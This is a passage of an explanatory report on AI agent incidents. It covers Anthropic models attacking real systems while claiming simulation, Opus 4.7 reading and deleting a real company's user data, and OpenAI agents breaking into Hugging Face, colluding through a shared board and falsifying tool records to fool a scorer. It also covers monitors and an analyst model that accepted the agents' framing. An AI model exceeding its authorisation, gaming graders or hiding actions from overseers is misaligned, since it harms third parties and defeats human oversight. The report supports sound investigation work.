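Researchers' experience doesn't show that their reading of a model's reasoning is accurate, though it should help them recognise familiar ways in which text can mislead. In this incident, experienced researchers read the reasoning and drew a conclusion that they later had to withdraw. From the start, the model's repeated statement that it was in a simulation was weak evidence that it believed this, because a model that wanted an excuse would have written it too. If, to use invented figures, a sincere model wrote it in 95% of runs and one that wanted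 an excuse wrote it in 90%, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06. Repeating the statement hundreds of times in one run adds very little evidence.

In the simulated exercise, too, Mythos 5 never did severe harm while writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. In 76% of the harmful runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. The model may do harm only when it believes that nobody will suffer, or it may find a reason to believe this whenever it is about to do harm, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

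Anthropic is right to put little weight on the activations in this case, since its revision would stand without them. Most of the evidence that changed its view was text that the researchers could compare across conditions: the same tool outputs with and without their context, the same question asked openly and in private, and the same decision with and without signs of a real system. Such comparisons are a better reason to trust a result than familiarity with the method. Anthropic has the most confidence in them because they depend less on whether the model that grades the results is well calibrated.

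The best method also depends on the question. The written reasoning at actions 81 and 82 is the best evidence that the model registered the possibility of a real attack. The edited transcripts are a better guide to why it went ahead than anything it said, because they show what it did when the evidence in front of it changed. None of the four methods gives a strong answer to whether it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

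### Outside reviews

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch that its first search had missed.

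According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks root cause investigations should ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. These questions are harder to answer than whether the model wrote that it was in a simulation, and they require access that few outsiders have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced such access for six METR employees. They can publish their assessments of risks and incidents without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

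METR does not appear to have published findings on the hacking incidents by early November. Its 5 November report is about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation of the incidents.

Anthropic has also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis, although no detailed reanalysis seems to have appeared yet. With the transcript alone, outsiders can check how Anthropic classified the model's reasoning and give other models the original prompt and tool outputs. They can't read the activations, and only the few organisations with access to Mythos 5 could rerun the model.

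The closest thing to an independent test comes from a different incident with the same model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* covers reviews that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic published on 23 October. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the attack failed. When Anthropic reran the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

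AISI found that the model often acknowledged the risk of harm when asked, then continued. It continued even after AISI told it repeatedly that its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the PyPI transcript, one explicit line was enough to stop the upload by its original route. The tasks and wording differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but AISI's finding makes it harder to argue that Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated.

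## A model that stopped and one that did not: two more Anthropic incidents

Mythos 5 was still preparing an attack when its session timed out. In another incident Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model of roughly the same ability broke into a real system, wrote that the company it had reached was real and outside the exercise, and stopped. Anthropic's later experiments support the obvious explanation, that the model stopped because it recognised that the company was real, but they also show that it would usually have carried on.

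### How the research model came to stop

The model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise and reached its targets through a gateway. According to its prompt, there was no internet access, but the targets were online and the model could route traffic through them. Partway through, the software shut down the target machine, which had a 24-hour limit. The model discovered this at action 486 and began searching for the machine.

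The model then used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet it had found was real. One security certificate exactly matched the genuine, published one, but a reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which it judged far too fast for a real connection. It concluded it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It scanned the addresses around its old target, assumed the machines there were other competitors' targets, and began breaking into them at around action 772. It gained access to one system, where it downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. At action 1,238, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

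The stop may have prevented further damage, but it came more than 400 actions after the first break-in attempts, so this was an incident as well as a near-miss. Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly on what triggered the stop. In July, it said the model had realised that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and in September it pointed to the company's name. Both may have contributed.

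### Whether recognition explains the stop

Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, let it take up to ten actions, and counted how often it backed off.

| Version of the transcript | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.5% |
| The company's name or other details look fictitious | 0% |
| The model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
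| Its reasoning begins by saying that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Its reasoning begins by saying that the target is real | 100% |

The first two rows support the model's explanation. The calculation that credited the deadline with at least 56% of the database deletions gives, in this case,

lower limit = (0.055 − 0) / 0.055 = 100%

If the rates are exact, the model would not have stopped without the signs that the company was real. The rates have some sampling error, but with 200 replays of each version, for example, a split of 11 stops to none would be very unlikely by chance. A more serious weakness is that the edit added signs of a fake company as well as removing signs of a real one. A version that left the company unidentified would show whether the model needed signs of a real company to stop, or would stop as long as it saw no signs of a fake one.

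The signs of a real company were therefore necessary, or nearly so, but they were seldom enough to make the model stop. It carried on in 94.5% of the unedited replays, all of which contained those signs. The last row shows that an explicit statement in the model's own reasoning was always enough. The difference is large even against the neutral statement's 14%, which is the fair comparison because adding any words to the reasoning may have some effect.

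These figures don't show whether the model usually failed to conclude that the company was real, or reached that conclusion and continued anyway. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model wrote that the company was real in the unedited replays. If it did so in 6% of them, it stopped almost every time it recognised the company, and developers should work on how it judges evidence. If it did so in 60%, recognising the company usually made no difference, and the problem is what the model is willing to do to real companies. The 100% figure suggests that the model usually failed to recognise the company as real, but a blunt statement at the start of the reasoning may be harder to ignore than a conclusion the model reaches by itself.

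### Whether it would have stopped later

A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions might be acceptable if the model gets many such chances. If each window of ten actions were independent of the others, the probability of stopping at some point in the next ten windows, or 100 actions, would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

Suppose instead that the model takes the company's name seriously in one replay out of ten, and then has a 55% chance of stopping in each window, while in the other nine it never stops. The chance of stopping in the first window would still be 5.5%, but the chance of stopping within ten windows would be only about 10%. In the most extreme case, every replay that stopped at all would stop in the first window, and the total would stay at 5.5%.

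Anthropic says it doesn't know how strongly the decisions are correlated, but its findings suggest that they are to some degree. The momentum effect it suspected in Mythos 5 appeared in all three incidents it studied closely. If continuing makes a model more likely to continue, 43% is too high. New evidence could have the opposite effect, since a model that keeps exploring a real company's systems will keep finding signs that the company is real. Longer replays would help settle this, although another model would have to invent the tool outputs.

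Stopping was also rare in other models. When Anthropic gave eight of them the same transcript, Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the other six in none. In July, Anthropic had noted that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped, and called this consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. The replays undermine that inference, although the comparison is rough, as it was with the Mythos 5 transcript. A single good action, particularly one the same model seldom repeats, is weak evidence of good values, just as a single bad action is weak evidence of misalignment.

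### A way out of the task

The research model had no way to end the exercise after its target disappeared. To test whether this mattered, Anthropic ran replays with an added command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and told the model it would not be penalised for using the command if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started where it found its target gone. It quit within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

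Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real. The 100% figure doesn't show that, because at that point the model had a broken exercise and permission to leave, but had not yet begun to debate whether the internet was real. If worry about real victims had been the main reason for quitting, we might expect more exits during the debate, when that worry appeared in the model's written reasoning, though by then it had also put more effort into finding another route. The experiment is better evidence that the lack of an exit helped cause the attack.

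### How the model weighed the evidence

During its long debate, the model described 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the remaining 7%. A separate instance of the model, which saw the same pieces of evidence one at a time and out of context, judged that 66% pointed to the real internet. Anthropic concludes that the model was biased towards the answer that let it continue.

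The gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, which was 1% against 79%. But Mythos 5 hardly discussed the question, while the research model's figures come only from the period when it was discussing little else. As with Mythos 5, part of the gap may be a reasonable response to being told in the prompt that there was no internet. A third of the evidence didn't look clearly real even to the separate instance.

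When the researchers replayed the debate, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its mistake was typical, but its later decision to stop was atypical. In other replays, they showed it only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real. The model recognized this and never attacked those targets, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated. This supports Anthropic's view that the model's drive to finish made it prone to mistaking a real target for a simulated one, since a model that keeps looking for a permissible target has many chances to make that mistake.

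### Admissions of bias

After the debate, the researchers told the model that it had treated results suggesting a simulation as decisive and explained away results suggesting a real system, and asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer and conceded it fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it also changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

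This question is leading because it describes the bias as a fact and leaves the model to decide whether to call it a bias. Such suggestions can change a model's answers even about simple facts. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models made more errors when users added a wrong guess, such as asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London. Models trained to be warmer were more easily swayed.

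Models also confess to things they don't do, some much more often than others. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned Llama-3.3-70B about traits it hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the trait, while two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5%. A reviewer therefore can't apply one model's false-confession rate to another, and nobody has published a rate for Anthropic's research model.

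Other models' answers give some idea of how leading the question was. Anthropic asked nine models about bias at the point in the same transcript just after the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias nearly every time, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so only about 37% of the time, so a model can evidently resist the suggestion. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not written the reasoning they were criticising, which means a model can make this admission just by reading the transcript. The research model's concessions therefore don't show that it remembered being biased, or that it knew at the time.

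The missing control is a transcript in which the model weighed similar evidence fairly. Suppose, using invented figures, that when asked about that transcript the model would concede some bias in 80% of its answers and full bias in 10%. A partial concession would then have a likelihood ratio of only 100/80, or 1.25, and would raise a reviewer's estimate that the reasoning was biased from 50% to 56%. A full concession would have a ratio of 6 and raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. The reviewer could also accuse the model of the opposite bias, towards believing the internet was real, and see whether it agreed again.

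The content of an admission may be more useful than its frequency, because a reviewer can check the content. In one answer, the model said it had jumped to the theory that something was intercepting its connection because the theory fitted its story, but it denied having explained away the certificates. In another, it said it had no evidence of interception and would correct its notes. From both answers, the reviewer can tell which passages to check. The case for bias rests on the comparison between 31% and 66%, which would be the same even if the model had denied everything.

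### Signs of rationalisation in the activations

Anthropic also asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said it would not in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it still continued with the task, usually because it argued that the target was simulated or because it narrowed its plan.

These answers may be honest. They are consistent with the replays, where the model always backed off if its reasoning began by saying that the target was real. But a promise not to attack real systems offers little protection if the model can nearly always find a reason to think a system is simulated.

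The researchers applied an NLA to the 210 answers and, using the same threshold as for Mythos 5, found a stable signal of rationalisation in ten of them (4.8%). This time they also had a comparison group of answers in which the model acknowledged that its targets were real and chose to stop, and they found no reliable signal there. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model sometimes made up justifications when it should, in a sense, have known better.

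How much the comparison adds depends on the size of the group, which Anthropic doesn't give. If the true rate were 4.8% in both groups, the chance of finding no signal in n answers would be

(1 − 0.048)ⁿ

With 15 answers (225 minus 210), the chance of finding none is about 48%, so finding none would mean almost nothing. With 100 answers, the chance is under 1%. The group would need about 60 answers before finding none became surprising at the usual 5% level.

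Even a large group of answers that end in stopping couldn't rule out the innocent explanation Anthropic raised for Mythos 5, that the NLA only summarises the text, because those answers contain no argument for continuing. A better comparison would use answers in which the model correctly argues that a target is simulated and then continues.

In the original run, the NLA consistently signalled rationalisation at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but was still finding reasons to go on. Elsewhere in the model's reasoning, the researchers found no activation evidence of hidden doubts or of an unwritten belief that the environment was real. This is only weak evidence that the model sincerely believed the environment was a replica for most of the run, because nobody knows how often these tools would detect hidden doubts or beliefs if they existed.

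### The model that called its target real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. At action 1,820, it wrote that this was a real website, and at action 1,863, it wrote that the site had 433 real users. It downloaded their email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories before it lost access.

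The model attacked the same business in three other runs of the exercise. Anthropic reports that the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In the run they studied most closely, the researchers questioned the model at different points during the attack. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in the rest it was unsure. In 75% it said it was authorised to access the system, and it was again unsure in the rest. When they asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

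The question about the system seems to have listed these three possibilities, so the idea of an arrangement may have come partly from the researchers. In its own reasoning, the model had relied on the simpler grounds that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the names matched. It also found accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. A model could easily mistake these for the organisers' work. But even by its own estimate, the model was taking a one-in-four chance of attacking an unconnected business.

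### Authorisation and the effect of a challenge

When Anthropic replayed key moments, Opus 4.7's reasoning included questions about who owned the system, or whether the model was authorised, in only 1.5% of runs. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. In one exchange, it had just put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. After the researchers' questions, it said it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a production system, and listed actions it should not have taken.

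The model made this concession in answer to a leading question, which asked what it should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission. The question also drew attention to the absence of any such grant in the prompt, which anyone could check. The concession shows that the model could work out that it lacked permission once somebody raised the matter, but not that it had known this during the attack. Mythos 5 often did the opposite when challenged and withdrew an admission of possible harm. A reviewer who counted both models' final answers as confessions or denials would mostly be measuring how the models respond to pressure.

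Editing the transcript is a better test of whether authorisation mattered. In one version, the researchers made the target look more real by adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years. In two others, they made it clearer that the model lacked permission.

| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
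|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. Assuming that number, the banner lowered the rate of action by about 46 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 to 64. The registration record lowered it by two points, but the interval extends from a 21-point decrease to a 17-point increase, so a moderate effect remains possible.

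The model may have treated the banner as an order to stay out, as well as evidence that the target was outside the exercise. Researchers could test this by putting the same banner on the fictional target, which the model was allowed to attack. If it stopped there too, it would be obeying any notice that forbids access, whatever it believed about the exercise. If it ignored the banner there but stopped at the real target, its view of what the exercise covered would more likely explain why it stopped.

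### Why the written reasoning was a better guide here

A reviewer could have predicted the results of these edits from Opus 4.7's reasoning alone. The model had already written that the site was real, so more proof should have changed little. It had justified the attack by treating the site as part of the exercise, so evidence that the site was not part of it should have reduced the attacks. The same approach would have failed for Mythos 5, whose attack did not slow when there were stronger signs that the system was real.

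Opus 4.7's statement that it was reading real users' data was also harder to dismiss as an excuse than a claim that nobody real would be affected, because it did little to justify continuing. The statement was correct, and the evidence for it was easy to recognize. When Anthropic showed the transcript to nine models, nearly all of them said almost every time that the systems were real. Anthropic's offline monitor, which accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack.

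The reasoning was still incomplete, because it contained almost nothing about permission. A reviewer could find that omission only by asking what a careful person would have considered before entering the system. The same omission occurred in the fourth incident, where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later broke into a third party's machine. According to Anthropic, the model never questioned in its written reasoning whether it was authorised, yet when researchers asked, it answered every time that it was authorised.

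## The Hugging Face investigation: unreliable records and a model that could not be questioned

The outside researchers who investigated a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents could not question the model behind most of the attack, rerun it or read its activations, all of which Anthropic could do with its own models. They had to infer what the agents did, and why, almost entirely from what the agents had written, and the agents had falsified some of the records.

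### The attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and a technical report OpenAI published the same day agree on the main events. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and stuck agents began exploring. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents came to use it this way. Agents also reached the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700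 agents took part in an attack on the company, running commands inside its production systems and copying four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

### Six days on site

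Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

At first the investigators had far less. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. To see how much was missing, they picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found six. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

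For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that contained the board's address. The investigators could then identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 sampled messages. The true share could still be about 95%, given the sample size, but this was a clear improvement. They discovered that agents had falsified records only after they had this larger set. A reviewer who receives transcripts selected by someone else can use the same test if she has a second record to draw the sample from.

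The investigators could not question the research model or rerun it. OpenAI had moved it to restricted storage and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Neither report mentions analysis of activations. OpenAI based its retrospective reviews on chains of thought, actions and final outputs. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but they describe no replays with it, and a replay would have given only indirect evidence about the research model, which was trained differently.

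After the incident, OpenAI ran one experiment that bears on its cause, testing how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its coding product. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and the comparison changes both the instructions and the software, so it can't show which of them lowered the rate.

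### Motives inferred from reasoning

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to tag the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 could receive several tags.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
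| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, the program that would grade the agents, and not about stealing answers. The figure of 97 can't support that by itself, because at least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100). Nearly all of them wanted both to understand the scorer and to steal answers.

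The comparison depends instead on a second classification, of each agent's primary motive. About 60% of agents were tagged as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the tagging carefully. A moderate error in one direction could produce the gap. For example, if 45 of every 100 agents belonged in each group, wrongly tagging a third of the second group as scorer-focused would give 60% and 30%.

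OpenAI gives a different motive. It says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and that they inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they call for different fixes. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could make this less likely by removing impossible tasks and keeping solutions out of reach. If they already had answers and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate, they were trying to deceive the grader, and they might do the same on a task that is merely difficult.

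The order of events is stronger evidence for the investigators' account than the tags are. Agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of the first message on the board, more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face. They didn't simply submit the flag, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. An agent that already has the answer and thinks the task has no legitimate solution has little reason to steal the answer.

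Even so, there may have been no single motive. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and broadly hoped to find something interesting. To narrow down the motives, a reviewer could replay an agent's transcript from just before it joined, editing a message on the board to mention that Hugging Face held solutions but not mention the scorer, and then try the reverse. If the investigators are right, leaving out the scorer should reduce participation more than leaving out the solutions.

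OpenAI also has evidence about cause that doesn't depend on interpreting anyone's reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This strongly suggests that impossible tasks led agents to join the board. Part of the effect may come from the extra time spent working, because agents that can't solve a task work longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

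The chain of thought is better evidence of what the agents had recognised. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often wrote that their behaviour was not what the task intended. They found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent had clearly recognised that the attack was out of bounds. It is less certain that its peers' example made it continue, because models in the hint experiments often left real influences out of their reasoning. A replay without the other agents' messages would test that too.

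### Falsified tool records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified records of their tool use, so the recorded command or output didn't match what had happened on the machine. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents wanted a way to fool the scorer they believed would read their transcripts. At least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

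The true share of falsified transcripts is probably higher than 7%, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. If the search caught 60% of falsified transcripts (an invented figure), there would be 160 in total, and about 5% of the transcripts that appeared clean would contain false records. The investigators also can't rule out subtler falsification, though they would have expected to see some moderately sophisticated cases if agents had got that far. They found no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript.

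OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, since their transcripts came from OpenAI. Perhaps the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, or OpenAI was describing different attempts. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

In the malicious Python package case, a reviewer would have done best to read the commands and their results before the model's explanation of them. That approach would have been less reliable for the Hugging Face transcripts, because there the agents falsified the commands and results and openly described doing so in their reasoning.

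The agents seemed uninterested in altering the reasoning itself, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. A search of all the transcripts found no attempts to manipulate it. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents thought this. They suggest that the idea may come from the agents' reading of the ExploitGym paper, or from OpenAI's efforts not to train on chains of thought, which could have taught the models that graders ignore them.

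These chains of thought are more useful to a reviewer because the agents had no apparent motive to write them for an audience. That advantage could disappear in a model that expects its reasoning to be read. OpenAI plans to extend its chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which a model has tools. If the results influence training, models may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, as they did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

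Falsified records can mislead a reviewer about what happened on the machine, but they do less damage to evidence about the model's computation. The agents' method could not show them any output missing from the transcript, so even a transcript with a false output records what the model had in its context. A reviewer could rerun the model from that transcript, or recompute its activations, under the original conditions.

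To establish what happened, she needs a record that the agent could not write to. If the database agent's transcript shows a harmless listing of files at 14:02 but the database server's log shows a deletion at the same moment, she should believe the log, provided the agent could not change it. OpenAI's own inquiry benefited from such a record. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

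Agreement between records is weaker evidence when an agent could have changed both. The investigators relied heavily on matching the board's messages to transcripts. But agents had gained administrator access to the package store before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only failed attempts to alter the messages and little reason for agents to try. They think it unlikely that agents succeeded, but can't rule it out.

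### GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol searched for particular kinds of behaviour, chose examples and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

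This added a second layer of self-report, because a model that had taken part in the attack was describing the agents' descriptions of their own conduct. Sol made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data when it drew a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. More troublingly, it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

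In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked for a second analysis, which suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board. Anthropic's monitor made a similar error when it accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation.

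The investigators noticed no outright lies. But they say they can't rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled them, and they aren't confident they would have caught it. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds, and the investigators worried that reading about this might make it more inclined to collude again.

Such a bias would affect some findings more than others. The attack is well established, because Hugging Face's account and the messages on the board support it. The finding that agents very rarely reasoned about evading detection by people is much more vulnerable to this bias, because it rests on Sol finding few examples, and a sympathetic analyst would also find few. One agent chose a method because it would look less suspicious, but Sol dismissed this example on the grounds that the agent had an automated filter in mind. That may be right,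 but judgements of this kind most need an independent reader. The same caution applies to the finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did.

Wijk and colleagues tested some of Sol's work against known answers. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so Sol's agents built a method for estimating it. In about 139,000 cases where the real time was available, the median error was 12 seconds. Wijk and colleagues describe no comparable test for the searches for deception.

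Reviewers could easily set up such a test by planting transcripts with known deceptions among the real ones and counting how many the analyst reports. If it reported 27 of 30 deceptions by another company's model but only 15 of 30 by a model from its own family, its failure to find deception in the incident would be much weaker evidence that there was none. Reviewers could also give the same transcripts to another developer's model, which would be less likely to share Sol's biases, although two models can still make the same mistake. People could read a random sample in full to check both what the analyst reports and what it leaves out.

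### The dispute over scope and redaction

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. This scope excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. It also excluded three matters that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

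OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except what they point out in the text.

Critics argue that this should not be called an independent investigation. The company under investigation chose the period, supplied the data, could delete text and could decide not to invite the investigators again. Some compare it unfavourably with air-accident inquiries, in which investigators don't need the airline's permission. Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, but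 they stand by their substantive claims.

In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice to address gaps they had identified. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the investigators found its staff forthcoming. They took no payment apart from the credit for running models. The published result also differs from OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and of whether the agents had falsified records, which suggests that OpenAI did not use its power over the text to impose its version of events.

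The limits on scope therefore seem more serious than the redactions. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This explanation may well be correct, but it comes from OpenAI's own review of chains of thought, and outsiders had no mandate to check it.

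### Preserving the evidence and opening it

The obstacles in this case show what a developer would have to preserve, and to whom it would have to give access, for outsiders to test an explanation.

| Evidence | What the outside investigators had | What fuller access would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The model | No access to the research model | Follow-up questions, and replays without the other agents' messages |
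| The full context of each run | Nearly all the relevant transcripts, many with small gaps | Replays from any point, including those now missing |
| Activations | None mentioned | A search for concepts that the agents did not write about |
| Records the agents could not alter | Exact times for 20 actions, and Hugging Face's published timeline | A systematic search for falsified tool records |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Answers about how training produced the behaviour |

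Recording a model's exact version, as Ezell and colleagues propose, helps only if the model is still available. OpenAI seems to have kept the research model, since it says it isolated the saved versions in restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. A developer doesn't need to have stored the activations during the incident, because it can recompute them from the weights and the full context. But it can't recompute them for missing parts of a transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that environment resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

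OpenAI had a good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but replays could still be possible. Reviewers could run the model on an isolated machine, with another program simulating its tools' replies, and submit their edited transcripts through OpenAI's staff. Simulated tools have weaknesses, but reviewers could still find out whether an agent joins the attack when nobody on the board has suggested it.

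Access to staff and to a wider range of transcripts matters for the questions this investigation had to leave out. METR's later agreement with Anthropic provides for both. The experience at OpenAI also suggests that investigators should be able to ask for more data as they learn what is missing. On 3 August, Wijk and colleagues proposed a wider set of records to check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantially longer. It provided most of what they wanted in mid-August, after they warned in a second draft of their report that they might be missing important events.

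## What deployed agents told their users after causing damage

The outside investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' raw reasoning, but a company whose coding agent has deleted a database usually has only its own logs and a chat window. Most people in that position therefore ask the agent what happened. Its reply can contain three kinds of claim, and each needs a different check.

"The database can't be restored" is a claim about the world, which the user can check by trying to restore it. "I ran one delete command" is a claim about the agent's actions, which the user can check against a server log that the agent can't alter. "I thought it was the old copy" is a claim about the agent's motives, including its beliefs, which no log records. The user can only judge whether that claim fits what the agent had seen, or rerun the transcript with changes.

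### An unauthorised installation in a university laboratory

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) compares an agent's explanations with detailed logs. A laboratory at the University of Cincinnati used the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for daily operations. The agent could execute commands on the laboratory's machine, and a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

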